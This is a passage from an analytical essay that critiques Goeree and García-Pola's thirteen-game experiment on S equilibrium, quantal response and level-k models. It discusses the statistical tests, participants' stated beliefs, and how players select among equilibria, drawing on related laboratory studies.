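The G test treats each choice as independent, but a game with 120 choices has only eight participants, and someone who chose B in the last round is likely to choose it again. Repeated choices carry less information than the same number of choices by different people, so the test rejects models too easily.

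A standard correction for clustered data divides G by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of choices per person and ρ is the correlation between two choices by the same person. Goeree and García-Pola don't report ρ. If it were 0.3, which is only a guess, the divisor would be 5.2 for a game of fifteen rounds and 2.8 for one of seven. Rejections would drop from nine to four for logit QRE, from seven to six for level-k, from four to two for ε-proper and from five to none for ε-perfect. Logit QRE would still fail in g2, g3, g7 and g9. Level-k would still fail in g10 under almost any reasonable correction.

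Participants in the same session also influenced each other through feedback, so choices by different people aren't fully independent. By the strictest standard, each session counts as one observation, and many games had only one session.

The same problem affects the overall ranking of the models. Goeree and García-Pola compared the distributions of the models' G values using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They report that S equilibrium fits best, followed by ε-perfect, ε-proper, logit QRE and level-k, with the difference between each model and the next significant at the 1% level. But they count 2,163 observations when each model has only one G value for each of the thirteen games.

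With thirteen observations per model, the gap between two models would have to be about 0.64 to be significant at the 1% level. S equilibrium's leads over the other four models, between 0.75 and 0.89, would still be significant. Among those four, the only significant gap would be ε-perfect's lead of 0.68 over level-k. The gap between logit QRE and level-k is 0.24, which is too small to tell which of the two fits better.

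### Predicting games left out of the estimate

To check for overfitting, Goeree and García-Pola estimated each model's parameter from some of the games and used it to predict the rest. They repeated this for every combination of games. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the model on the left predicted better than the one at the top.

| | ε-perfect | ε-proper | Logit QRE | Level-k |
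|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S equilibrium** | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| **ε-perfect** | – | 74.2 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
| **ε-proper** | 25.8 | – | 84.7 | 88.5 |
| **Logit QRE** | 2.9 | 15.3 | – | 68.4 |

The first row has the same weakness as the test of fit. S equilibrium takes only ε from the other games, so if it can still use the best point in its set, as in the test of fit, its prediction depends partly on the data it is supposed to predict. A high ε also carries no penalty. Whenever g3 is among the games used for estimation, the estimate of ε has to rise towards 1, which gives S equilibrium its largest possible sets in all the other games. A model whose predictions lie on a curve, such as logit QRE, is penalized for a bad estimate, because a bad λ from one game produces a bad prediction in the next.

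The other rows are more informative, because each of those models picks points from a curve. The ε-perfect model beats logit QRE in 97% of comparisons, although both have one parameter. This suggests that, at least in these games, how often people make a mistake depends less on how much it lowers their payoff than the logit rule assumes. In g2, for instance, participants chose R, a mistake that lowered their payoff, exactly as often as Y, which did not lower it.

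These percentages aren't confidence levels, because the comparisons reuse the same games in overlapping combinations, so one unusual game can affect thousands of them. The number of comparisons also doesn't match an experiment with thirteen games. Goeree and García-Pola report 16,368, which is exactly the number of ways to choose 2 to 13 games from 14. With thirteen games and at least one left out for testing, there would be 8,177. The calculation may have included a game the paper doesn't report, or it may contain an error.

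### How far the ranking extends

Goeree and García-Pola chose games to raise particular problems for the older theories, which is a good way to find out where a theory breaks. One case is enough to reject a universal claim, so the failure of level-k in g10 counts in full, as does the failure of equal treatment of clones in g7. Averages are different. A pooled score of 0.52 against 0.38 depends on how many awkward games the experimenters included, and another researcher could have chosen games that were awkward for S equilibrium. G2 and g1, in which it scored only 0.33 and 0.13, show that such games aren't hard to find. (They designed G1, g1 and g4 to g6 mainly to study which equilibrium people select.)

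The experiment gives good reason to doubt that one logit parameter or one Poisson distribution of levels can describe play across varied games. It also supports restricting only the best option, as S equilibrium does, because people often ranked inferior options in the wrong order. It doesn't establish that S equilibrium would predict best in games not selected for the purpose, or that its lead would be as large if the scoring used session averages instead of individuals.

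Other researchers have done little to settle these questions. The paper appeared in July 2023, and UNSW's *Select Publications* list for Goeree includes it only as a preprint. Gui and Taşkesen cite it for the theoretical argument that M equilibrium's sets can be too permissive. No independent group seems to have published a replication of the experiment or a critique of its statistics.

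## Do players' stated beliefs match what the theories assume?

Two theories can predict the same choices but assume different beliefs. Participants in the thirteen-game experiment reported a belief in every round, so Goeree and García-Pola could test each theory's assumptions about beliefs separately from its predictions about choices.

The experimenters paid for beliefs with a form of the binarized scoring rule, from Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013). An honest report gives the best chance of winning the prize, but the advantage is small. Someone who thinks the chance of an action is p but reports q lowers their chance of winning by (p − q)². A participant in g2 who expects R, B and Y with chances of 6, 88 and 6% but reports 25, 52 and 23% lowers their chance of winning 40 Australian cents by about 6.5 percentage points on average. Only half of the rounds pay for beliefs,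 so the expected loss is 1.3 cents a round.

### What each theory requires

Game g1 shows how much the requirements differ. A player's own payoffs are these:

| | Other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 10 | 120 | 10 |
| **B** | 10 | 100 | 240 |
| **Y** | 10 | 110 | 120 |

Participants chose R 7% of the time, B 71% and Y 22%. In a QRE, every player's beliefs match these frequencies exactly. In the level-k model, a level-1 player expects each strategy to be played a third of the time, a level-2 player is certain that B will be played, and a level-3 player is certain that R will be played.

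S equilibrium requires only that B be the best reply to the belief, as it was to actual play. If b and y are the probabilities the belief assigns to B and Y, this holds whenever y is more than about 0.087 times b. M equilibrium also requires Y to rank above R, which holds when y is more than b/11. Both conditions allow a large region of beliefs, whereas QRE allows one point and level-k allows three.

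### Beliefs in the thirteen games

The last column of the table gives the percentage of beliefs that were consequentially unbiased in the sense of S equilibrium, meaning that the option that was best given the belief was also best given the average choices.

| Game | Level-k beliefs (%) | Best replies to own belief (%) | Most common choice | Average belief in that choice | Right best option (%) |
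|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 22.2 | 91.1 | R, 90% | 75% | 96.3 |
| G2 | 0.0 | 37.0 | B, 50% | 40% | 65.6 |
| G3 | 0.7 | 56.7 | B, 66% | 46% | 97.8 |
| g1 | 0.0 | 69.2 | B, 71% | 53% | 98.3 |
| g2 | 7.1 | 54.2 | B, 88% | 52% | 100 |
| g3 | 0.0 | 45.8 | Y, 48% | 46% | 58.8 |
| g4 | 8.9 | 89.3 | B, 91% | 56% | 98.2 |
| g5 | 1.8 | 66.1 | R, 77% | 53% | 82.1 |
| g6 | 14.3 | 89.3 | Y, 91% | 66% | 98.2 |
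| g7 | 0.0 | 62.5 | R, 65% | 60% | 60.0 |
| g8 | 5.8 | 77.5 | Y, 76% | 62% | 100 |
| g9 | 2.9 | 70.8 | R, 58% | 43% | 66.7 |
| g10 | 0.8 | 86.2 | B, 89% | 70% | 95.0 |
| All | 3.7 | 63.8 | | | 78.2 |

Average beliefs differed from average choices in every game, with p = 0.02 in g3 and p < 0.01 in the others. Goeree and García-Pola conclude that the data reject QRE's assumption of correct beliefs. In all thirteen games, the average belief correctly ranked the most common strategy first but understated its share, by 18 percentage points on average. The gap averaged 28 points in the three games that lasted seven rounds and 15 in the others, so participants may still have been learning, though three games are too few to be confident of this.

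Only 3.7% of stated beliefs matched a level-k belief. This test is strict because the model allows only isolated points, so a participant who was 95% sure of B would presumably count as a miss. The average belief in g10 is better evidence. Level-1 players should expect B a third of the time there, and all higher levels should be certain of R, so the average belief in B can't exceed one third for any mixture of levels. The average was 70%, which is too far above that limit for imprecise reporting to explain.

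Level-k players should also choose the best reply to their beliefs. Participants did so 63.8% of the time, well above the one-third expected from random choice. Another 25.6% of choices were second-best replies, and 10.6% were third-best. This pattern is consistent with any theory in which people make mistakes but prefer better options.

Goeree and García-Pola write that the best reply is the most frequent, which is true of the pooled data but not of G2. In that game, 37% of choices were best replies, 20% were second-best and 43% were third-best, the worst option given the participants' stated beliefs. Just over half of all the third-best replies in the experiment came from G2. This is also a problem for S equilibrium, which fits the average choices in G2 perfectly but assumes that people mostly choose what is best given their beliefs. G2 has three players, so working out the best reply means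 combining the chances of two opponents' choices, which some participants may not have done.

### How much the 78% figure shows

Goeree and García-Pola report that 78% of beliefs were consequentially unbiased and call this a vast majority. They subtract the size of the predicted region from the hit rate when they score choices, but not when they score beliefs.

In g1, the correction removes nearly all of the success. B is a better reply than R when 230y exceeds 20b, in which case it also beats Y. The boundary is a straight line from the R corner of the triangle, and 92% of possible beliefs lie on the side where B is best. Someone who dragged the bars at random would pass 92% of the time, and someone who had no idea what to expect and reported one third for each strategy would always pass. The observed 98.3% gives a score of only 0.06. M equilibrium's stricter condition hardly helps, since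 it still allows 91.7% of beliefs.

| Game | Right best option | Share of possible beliefs | Share of reported beliefs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | B | 92% | 98% | 0.06 |
| g2 | B or Y | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |
| g3 | Y | 33% | 59% | 0.25 |

The 100% result in g2 is uninformative. B and Y tie as best replies to the reported average choices, and R is never the unique best reply, so B or Y is a best reply to any belief. The 100% can't mean that B was the best reply to every stated belief, because 88% of choices were B but only 54% of choices were best replies.

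The pooled figure seems to use a different count for g2. Weighting each game's percentage by its number of choices gives 83.5% rather than the pooled 78.2%, although the same weighting reproduces the pooled best-reply rate. The two figures would agree if about 52% of beliefs in g2 favoured B. Half of all possible beliefs favour B, so the score would still be only about 0.02. The entry for G3 is also hard to reconcile with the rest of its row. If 98% of beliefs implied the same best option, the best-reply rate would have to be within about two points of that option's share of choices, but the rate was 57% and the shares were 7%, 66% and 27%. The 52% estimate for g2 depends on the G3 entry, so it is uncertain too.

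The result in g3 is more impressive, since participants' stated beliefs met the condition much more often than chance, and only a third of possible beliefs meet it. But 41% of stated beliefs implied that the wrong option was best. As with the clusters of beliefs in DS1 and DS2, people who faced the same mix of opponents disagreed about which option was best, which S equilibrium doesn't allow.

The strongest support comes from g10. A participant with no idea what to expect would have thought R was best, yet 95% of stated beliefs correctly implied that B was best. Participants had evidently learned enough about each other to identify the right option, even though they underestimated how often others chose B.

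### Do people act on the beliefs they report?

Best-reply rates vary considerably between experiments. In *Elusive Beliefs*, Wolff and Bauer (2018) compare two earlier studies of similar three-strategy games. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found rates as low as 51%, and Rey-Biel found rates of 66 to 69%. The 63.8% rate falls between these results, so it is not unusual.

Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, tried to make best replies as easy as possible. A hundred people played eight three-strategy games without feedback. Before each choice they ranked the possible pairs of payoffs and estimated how many of ten opponents would pick each strategy, and their answers stayed on the screen while they chose. Only 54% of choices were best replies. Replacing money with each person's own ranking of the payoff pairs, to allow for concern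 about the other player's earnings, raised this to 57%. People made fewer mistakes when mistakes cost them more, as QRE predicts. They also avoided the best reply more often when it risked the lowest payoff in the game.

The cost of a mistake also matters when interpreting the g2 figures. A participant there who thinks Y is ten percentage points more likely than R can expect to earn two tokens more from Y than from B. Choosing B counts as a failure to best reply, but it costs the participant little more than a cent.

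Friedman and Ward (2024), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, had 110 students play two-strategy games resembling matching pennies and report their beliefs about people who had already played. One of player 1's payoffs varied between games, while player 2's payoffs stayed the same. Player 1 chose a best reply 64% of the time, and player 2, who had the easier decision, did so 85% of the time.

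Each participant reported a belief about the same game five times without learning any results. The highest and lowest of these five reports differed by 25 points on average for player 1 and 21 for player 2. People's choices moved with their reports, so the variation wasn't just careless typing. When player 2's beliefs were at least 30 points from indifference, a one-point change in belief still changed the chance of choosing a strategy by about half a point. Quantal response models can use these changes in choice probability, but S equilibrium can't.

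Friedman and Ward also tested monotonicity, the condition that people choose the better option more often than not. Player 2 met this condition at every level of belief, but player 1 seemed not to. In one game, the riskier strategy was better whenever player 1 put at least a 20% chance on the opponent's favourable move, but most people chose it only above about 35%. Friedman and Ward counted this as a failure of monotonicity in a 2019 version of the paper. By 2024 they no longer rejected the condition, because the apparent violation disappears if player 1 values each additional unit of payoff a little less than the last.

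### Can the reports be trusted?

A defender of QRE could reply that participants had roughly correct beliefs but reported them badly. There is good evidence for part of this. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that the binarized scoring rule pulls reports towards the centre. Telling people more about how the rule paid made them less truthful, and when they chose directly among the incentives it offers, most didn't pick the option that theory says is best. In a 2020 working paper, *Belief Elicitation*, they put the rate of false reports above 40% when participants had full information about the incentives, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. (*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias, but from the original data rather than a new experiment.)

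The thirteen games do show a pull towards the centre, so some of the evidence against QRE may come from the payment rule, though it is hard to say how much. Goeree and García-Pola used a simplified version of the rule and told participants that honest reports gave them the best chance of winning, but after each round they also showed them how the draw worked. Most of the sessions were online, where paying for accuracy may achieve less than theorists hope. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a comparison by Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon in which elaborate payment rules didn't always produce better data than simply asking.

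The same bias matters little for S equilibrium. In g1, g2 and g3, moving a report straight towards the centre of the triangle never makes a right answer wrong, and in g1 it can make a wrong answer right. In g10 it could make a right answer wrong, so the 95% there is more convincing. But any shift in the average report makes QRE fail the test.

Reporting error can't explain all the evidence against correct beliefs, however. Friedman and Ward used a different payment rule and had participants type in whole numbers, and player 2's stated beliefs about player 1 were too extreme instead of too central. Suppose that player 2's true beliefs were right on median and that reports were equally likely to be too high or too low. Half of the true beliefs would then be above player 1's actual frequency, and the reports of those beliefs could all be above it too. At most half of the reports of the remaining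 beliefs could be above it, so at most three quarters of all reports could exceed the actual frequency. In Friedman and Ward's example game, far more did. They couldn't reject the hypothesis that player 1's beliefs were correct. Their participants got no feedback, so this is weaker evidence about experienced players, for whom McKelvey and Palfrey also intended QRE.

Noisy beliefs also make people look less consistent than they are. In Wolff and Bauer's model, a person is unsure what to believe and consults one momentary impression when choosing and another when reporting. If each impression favours the wrong one of two options with probability e, the choice fits the report with probability

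e² + (1 − e)².

With e = 0.2 this is 68%, even though the person always acts on their current impression. To test the idea, Wolff and Bauer showed 55 people samples of earlier choices and had them choose among four boxes. Participants won if their opponent had picked a different box. When the sample agreed with a participant's stated belief about the least popular box, larger samples led to more best replies. Some noise remained even when participants had no need to guess. In the last round, they saw all 360 earlier choices, and 11 of them still named the wrong box as least likely.

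Players can also base their beliefs on an option's position in a list rather than on strategic reasoning. Wolff (2023) found that about a quarter of players in a similar game expected others to favour the middle of the list. Quantal response doesn't easily explain these players' choices either.

### Asking about beliefs can change play

Friedman and Ward's participants first played without reporting beliefs and then played again while reporting them. Player 1's choices shifted noticeably in the second stage, in a direction that suggests more steps of reasoning, while player 2's hardly changed. Choices did not change in a separate group of 54 people who played both stages without reporting beliefs, so asking for beliefs probably caused the shift. Alempaki and colleagues found no such effect when they compared their participants with 94 others who only chose strategies.

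Goeree and García-Pola asked for beliefs in every session, so they had no comparison group that played without the questions. If the questions made players think harder about their opponents, that could have affected how well every model fitted the choices. This would be a particular problem for level-k, whose parameter describes how many steps of reasoning players take.

### Predicting choices without describing beliefs

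Defenders of the older models could also give up the claim about beliefs. Goeree and García-Pola themselves describe QRE as "a model of choices not beliefs". On that reading, a QRE summarises how often people choose each strategy, and their reported beliefs don't matter.

Friedman has shown that in games like matching pennies, people who reply perfectly to noisy beliefs can produce the same choice frequencies as people who reply noisily to correct ones. Regular QRE, which assumes correct beliefs, could therefore fit the choices well even when players' beliefs are noisy. When Friedman and Ward removed either kind of noise from their description of each participant, the remaining kind predicted the choices about equally well.

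A model that fits one game for the wrong reason can predict badly in another. Friedman and Ward imagine a game in which player 1 chooses the better strategy 60% of the time, partly because of uncertainty about the opponent. In a second game, the two strategies have the same expected payoffs, 32 and 12, but these are certain, so beliefs about the opponent don't matter. A QRE fitted to the first game predicts 60% again, but nearly everyone would surely take the 32.

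Level-k similarly matches players' choices better than their beliefs. In the experiment by Alempaki and colleagues, half of all choices were the ones a level-1 player would make, compared with 27% for Nash equilibrium in the games where it is unique. But a level-1 player should expect opponents to choose at random, and these participants assigned an average probability of 52% to the opponent's level-1 strategy. The best reply to an opponent who is certain to use that strategy is the level-2 choice, which participants made only 41% of the time.

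## Which equilibrium do laboratory players settle on?

Several of the games in these experiments have more than one equilibrium, and the definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't favor any of them. Goeree and García-Pola think players settle on strategies that are best replies to many different beliefs, because people can arrive at them from almost any starting point. When only a few beliefs support a strategy, a small error is enough to lead players elsewhere.

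Their three-player game G1 illustrates the argument. In one symmetric equilibrium everybody plays R, and in the other everybody plays B a third of the time and Y two thirds of the time. Both are perfect. But the mixed equilibrium is a best reply only to beliefs on the curve

(2r + 2b − y)² = 2r(3b − r),

where r, b and y are the probabilities of R, B and Y. If players slip to R 1% of the time, for instance, B must have a probability of either 28.0% or 37.3%. At any other value B and Y earn different amounts, and nobody has a reason to mix them. A whole region of beliefs supports R, and 90% of the choices in the laboratory were R.

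This is a weaker test than it looks, because most theories of selection would also predict that people in G1 would prefer a pure equilibrium to a mixed one, as they did. Players have to be indifferent in a mixed equilibrium, so in almost every game only a thin set of beliefs supports one. People can still move towards such an equilibrium. In the running example, only one exact belief supports the symmetric equilibrium, yet the payoffs push a group of players towards it from either side.

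### Games that divide the classical refinements

Other games set perfect equilibrium against the stricter proper equilibrium.

| Game | Participants | Symmetric equilibria | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| g4 | 8 | R is perfect, B is proper | B 91%, R 5% |
| g5 | 8 | R is perfect, B is proper | R 77%, B 20% |
| g2 | 16 | B is perfect, Y is proper | B 88%, Y 6% |
| g6 | 8 | Y and two mixed equilibria, all proper | Y 91% |
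| g1 | 8 | R is the only equilibrium | B 71%, R 7% |

In g4, R is a best reply only if players make the mistake that lowers their payoff more, Y, more often than the one that lowers it less, B. Myerson thought this pattern implausible, and participants chose B, consistent with his view. The results went against his view in g5 and also in g2, where B is perfect but not proper. Neither refinement can select among the three equilibria in g6, because all of them are both perfect and proper.

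How often people make mistakes may explain the choices in g5. Participants chose the second most common strategy about a quarter as often as the first, and the third about a fifth as often as the second. A model in which each ratio is 0.235 fits these choices almost perfectly, so mistakes this frequent can support R, even though mistakes whose probability shrinks to zero, as Myerson assumes, can't.

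The failure in g1 is the most instructive. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays R and earns 10, and any other strategy would also earn 10 against R. Against the choices people made, B earned about 125 and R about 88. Everyone playing B isn't an equilibrium, because R earns 120 against B, while B earns 100. But B is the best reply as long as enough players choose Y, so those who chose Y gave the others a good reason to keep choosing B.

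The theoretical support for R in g1 is also weak. R is proper because it is the only equilibrium, but when mistakes are rare, Myerson's condition holds only if players choose B by mistake exactly twelve times as often as Y. At that ratio, the two mistakes lower a player's payoff by the same amount, so properness does not limit their relative frequency. At any other ratio, either R is no longer the best reply or players make the worse mistake more often than properness allows.

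Goeree and García-Pola offer one explanation for all these games: the average belief and the average choice fall in regions where the same option is best, whether or not that region contains a perfect or proper equilibrium. This describes the results well, but it relies on beliefs that the experimenters measured during play. To predict in advance which equilibrium players will settle on, a theorist would have to work out from the payoffs which region their beliefs will enter.

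The effective sample is also much smaller than the number of choices, because in each of g4, g5 and g6 a single group of eight people settled on one strategy. Another group might have settled on a different one. In g9, players chose R frequently in only one of the two sessions.

Perfection also predicted play poorly in a sequential game. Sadanand and Tsakas (2023), in *Selten's Horse*, had people play a version of the three-player game that Selten designed to illustrate the concept. The perfect equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 1. Another equilibrium gives payoffs of 3, 3 and 2, but it is not perfect because it relies on a poor plan by a player who never gets to move. Participants strongly avoided the perfect equilibrium. The outcome of the other equilibrium was the most common, perhaps simply because participants liked its payoffs.

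### Profect equilibrium

Goeree and Louis proposed a refinement between perfect and proper equilibrium. Take choice probabilities x that give every strategy some probability. They are ε-profect if, for every player i and any two strategies a and a′,

uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) < uᵢ(a′, x₋ᵢ) implies xᵢ(a) < min(ε, xᵢ(a′)).

A profect equilibrium is a limit of such choices as ε goes to zero. Unlike perfection, it requires mistakes that lose more payoff to be less common than mistakes that lose less. Properness is stricter and requires them to be infinitely less common. Every profect equilibrium is therefore perfect, and every proper equilibrium is profect. Since a proper equilibrium always exists, so does a profect one.

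Their example is a symmetric game with these payoffs for the row player:

| | Other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 | −17 |
| **Y** | −17 | 1 | 1 |

Since the probabilities add up to one, R earns 1 − b, B earns 1 − 18y and Y earns 1 − 18r. All three pure strategies are equilibria. The mixture of 5% R, 90% B and 5% Y is also an equilibrium, since it makes the three payoffs equal.

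Suppose everyone intends to play R. Slipping to Y is much worse than slipping to B, so properness requires slips to Y to be vanishingly rare compared with slips to B. But B earns more than R once slips to B are more than 18 times as common as slips to Y, so (R, R) is not proper. It is perfect, because R is still the best choice when players slip to Y half as often as to B.

Properness does rule out (B, B) and (Y, Y). B is the best reply near (B, B) only if players slip to R at least as often as to Y, although slipping to R lowers their payoff more. Y is the best reply near (Y, Y) only if they slip to B at least 18 times as often as to R, although B is the worse mistake.

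Only the mixed equilibrium is proper, and it is a best reply to just one belief, whereas R is the best reply to 90% of all possible beliefs. Goeree and Louis reasonably conclude that the proper equilibrium is irrelevant to real behaviour in this game, though they give no laboratory data for it. Properness also has its own failure in g2. It rules out B, which attracted 88% of choices, because supporting B requires people to choose R at least as often as Y, and R is the mistake that lowers their payoff more.

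### Risk dominance is already about beliefs

Economists compared equilibria by the beliefs that support them long before S equilibrium was introduced. In 1988 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten distinguished two reasons for choosing an equilibrium. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player earns more in it, and risk-dominates another if, roughly, it is the safer choice for players unsure what others will do.

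Suppose a risky action pays 10 if the other player also takes it and 0 otherwise, while a safe action always pays 7. The equilibrium in which both players take the risk is payoff-dominant. But the risky action is the best reply only if a player believes the other is more than 70% likely to take it. The safe action is best for 70% of the possible beliefs, so the equilibrium in which both play safe is risk-dominant.

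In a symmetric two-strategy coordination game like this one, choosing the equilibrium with the larger belief set is the same as choosing the risk-dominant one. The two rules also agree on any pair of strict equilibria in an asymmetric two-by-two game. Let u₁ and u₂ be the amounts that Row and Column would lose by deviating alone from the first equilibrium, and v₁ and v₂ the corresponding losses for the second. Harsanyi and Selten's rule selects the first if u₁u₂ > v₁v₂. The share of Row's beliefs that supports the first equilibrium is u₁/(u₁ + v₁), and Column's share is u₂/(u₂ + v₂). The share of all pairs of beliefs is therefore

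u₁u₂ / [(u₁ + v₁)(u₂ + v₂)].

For the second equilibrium, v₁v₂ replaces the numerator. The denominators are equal, so the larger product always has the larger belief set.

Belief-set size and risk dominance can lead to different selections in Goeree and Louis's game of chicken. In the equilibrium where Row plays A and Column plays B, Row would lose 4 and Column 1 by deviating alone. In the other strict equilibrium, the losses are 1 and 8. The two equilibria's belief sets cover 4/45 and 8/45 of the square, and risk dominance selects the second. But another 32/45 of beliefs (71%) make A the better choice for both players and support the region next to the mixed equilibrium. Comparing M or S sets by belief-set size, instead of comparing only the strict equilibria, would select that region. So in two-by-two games, belief-set size ranks the strict equilibria as risk dominance does but adds another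 candidate.

Risk dominance predicts laboratory play fairly well, though far from perfectly. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) cite several experiments in which it had substantial predictive power in simple coordination games. The game with costly messages described earlier fits this pattern, since players mostly chose the risk-dominant safe action when they couldn't send messages.

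Older experiments show that payoff dominance and risk dominance do not fully explain which equilibrium players reach. In 1990 Russell Cooper and co-authors found that the payoffs of a strategy nobody should play could affect the equilibrium people reached. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil studied groups whose earnings depended on the lowest effort anyone chose. Large groups soon fell to the lowest effort, the worst-paid equilibrium, while most fixed pairs reached the best one. In their 1991 experiment, earnings depended on the median choice instead, and the first round's median largely determined where a group ended up. Ernan Haruvy and Dale Stahl later compared selection rules in symmetric matrix games and found that rules that started from initial play and followed learning predicted the outcome better than payoff or risk dominance.

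### How many committed players does an equilibrium need?

Ehud Kalai proposed a simpler measure in 2020. The formation index of an equilibrium is the smallest number of players who, by committing to their equilibrium strategies, make it optimal for each remaining player to do the same, regardless of what the other remaining players do. An equilibrium with a high index is hard to establish, so Kalai calls it less viable. The related defection index is the number of players minus the formation index.

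Kim, Min and Wooders (2024), in *Viable Nash Equilibria*, tested the formation index with groups of 10 or 20 people, each of whom could participate or stay out. Participants earned €8 if their number exceeded a threshold and nothing otherwise. Anyone who stayed out got a lottery that paid €8 with a known probability. Everyone participating and no one participating are both equilibria, and the first has a formation index equal to the threshold. People faced four thresholds without learning any results, so the data show initial play rather than convergence.

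Kim and colleagues didn't set out to test belief-set size, but the same games allow such a test. Suppose each person believes that the others will participate independently, all with the same probability p. Participating is better if the chance of reaching the threshold exceeds the chance of winning the lottery. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of values of p for which participating is better, and the second is the percentage of people who participated.

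| Group size and lottery | Threshold at 20% of group | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people, 1/2 chance | 81 / 95 | 60 / 90 | 40 / 72 | 19 / 43 |
| 10 people, 1/2 chance | 82 / 97 | 61 / 93 | 39 / 70 | 18 / 37 |
| 20 people, 3/4 chance | 75 / 98 | 53 / 82 | 32 / 50 | 14 / 29 |

Within each row, participation falls as the threshold rises, as Kalai's index predicts. But the index does not depend on group size or the lottery. A threshold of 8 gives the same index in both group sizes, yet 90% participated in groups of 20 and only 37% in groups of 10. Belief-set size accounts for both group size and the lottery, and it ranks the twelve cases in order of participation, except for the one with 98% participation.

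Belief-set size predicted the ranking of these games much better than it predicted the more popular action in each. At a threshold of 60% with the even lottery, most beliefs favour staying out, but about 70% of people participated. Participation was selected by default on the screen, which may have raised that share. Even without the default, there is no reason why the majority should switch actions exactly where half of all beliefs favour each one.

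### Following QRE and level-k to their limits

A researcher can also select an equilibrium by following the main path of logit QRE until the noise vanishes. This path leads to R in g1 and Y in g2, though few people chose either. At a moderate noise level, its predictions almost exactly match the average choices in g1. A model can therefore describe play well at the noise level people exhibit and still select the wrong equilibrium as the noise vanishes.

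Level-k has a limit only if the chain of best replies settles down, which it doesn't in the running example. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2014), in *On the beliefs off the path*, used a sequential game in which it does. The game has several perfect equilibria, but QRE and level-k both lead to the same equilibrium, by different routes. Their analysis of how players' beliefs changed with experience favours the level-k route. Players moved gradually from level 1 to level 2 and from level 2 to equilibrium, though they sometimes fell back to level 1.

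### Tests in sequential and repeated games

Two experiments outside one-shot matrix games tested whether the size of the set of beliefs supporting an equilibrium outcome predicts play, with the predictions fixed beforehand. In *Equilibrium Selection in Sequential Games with Imperfect Information*, Eguia, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues (2018) proposed selecting the outcome supported by the largest set of beliefs. In their experiment, a supplier privately offered each of two retailers a high or a low price. A retailer who got an unexpected offer had to guess what the other had been offered, and whether an outcome was an equilibrium depended on that guess.

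In the first treatment, 81% of possible beliefs supported the low-price equilibrium and 10% the high-price one. In the second, 16% supported the low-price equilibrium and 93% the high-price one. Over the last five of 50 rounds, suppliers set high prices 8% of the time in the first treatment and 92% in the second, as the rule predicts. In the second half of the experiment, 74% of groups played an equilibrium, and the rule correctly predicted which one for 94% of those groups. Proper equilibrium, which selects low prices in both treatments, was correct for 54%.

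The gap between 94% and 54% comes entirely from the treatment where high prices prevailed, because the two theories make the same prediction for the other treatment. Where high prices prevailed, the supplier earned 56 from high prices and 40 from low ones, and each retailer earned 64 and 55, so payoff dominance also predicts high prices. The other treatment has no payoff-dominant equilibrium, since the supplier earned more with high prices and the retailers earned more with low ones. The belief sets there also differed greatly in size, and Eguia and colleagues expect their rule to do less well when the difference is small. They recommend it only when researchers have no good theory of how people form beliefs.

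Boczoń and colleagues studied a prisoner's dilemma repeated with a three-in-four chance of another round. They compared always defecting with a strategy that cooperates until somebody defects. Always defecting earns more if a player thinks the other player is unlikely enough to use the cooperative strategy. The range of probabilities for which this holds is called the "basin of attraction" of always defecting. If the range is wider than one half, always defecting is risk-dominant.

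With two players and a $9 temptation to defect, the basin was 1/3. With four players, all three others must cooperate, which raises the basin to the cube root of 1/3, or 0.69, if a player treats their choices as independent. Cooperation after the first round fell from 45% to under 1%. Cutting the temptation to $1 in groups of four brought the basin back to 1/3, and cooperation after the first round rose to 41%. First-round cooperation followed the basin less closely. It was 50% in the two-player game and 79% in the four-player game with the same basin, so the basin predicted lasting cooperation better than initial cooperation.

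These experiments also tested the influence of history. Some participants switched from groups of two to groups of four halfway through, and others did the reverse. By the last repeated game, first-round cooperation was 17% among those now in fours and 58% among those now in pairs, close to the levels in sessions where the group size never changed. Letting groups of four chat before playing had a far larger effect, raising first-round cooperation from almost nothing to 95%, though the payoffs and the basin were the same.

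### What the payoffs can't settle

Given these results, belief-set size is a useful first guess at players' choices, especially when one set is much larger than the others. In g1, B is the best reply to 92% of possible beliefs, and it was the most common choice. In g10, level-k predicts R, which only a small set of beliefs supports, but 89% of choices were B.

In other games the rule either makes no prediction or does not fully account for play. In g2, B is the best reply to half of all beliefs and Y to the other half, so the rule cannot explain why 88% chose B. In both DS1 and DS2, B is the best reply to 83% of beliefs, because the two games have the same payoff differences, yet play settled near B in one and scattered in the other. Goeree and García-Pola also point to G2 and G3, where average beliefs were statistically indistinguishable but Y is the best reply to a much larger set of beliefs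 in G2. B was indeed less common in G2 than in G3, but Y's share was only 3 percentage points higher, while R's was 13 points higher.

The size of a set also depends on whether the game includes duplicate strategies. In the game with payoffs of 10 and 7, the risky action is best for 30% of beliefs. If an exact copy of it is added as a third strategy, the possible beliefs form a triangle, and taking the risk is best over 51% of its area. The rule now selects the risky equilibrium, although the available outcomes haven't changed. Eguia and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is sensitive to copies. A copy may also affect what people choose, but not necessarily in the way the rule predicts.

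In S equilibrium, the tolerance determines which sets exist. In the chain-store game, the set in which the Entrant mostly stays out has the most supporting beliefs, but it exists only if the tolerance is above one half. A theorist who selects the set with the most supporting beliefs would therefore predict entry or no entry depending on the fitted tolerance.

Using area also assumes that every belief is equally likely, whereas real players bring expectations from the screen layout, the size of the payoffs and earlier rounds. A more complete theory would describe players' initial beliefs and how experience changes them. Testing it would require many separate groups to play each game, since one session shows only where one group ended up.

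## Would stronger versions of the rival models close the gap?

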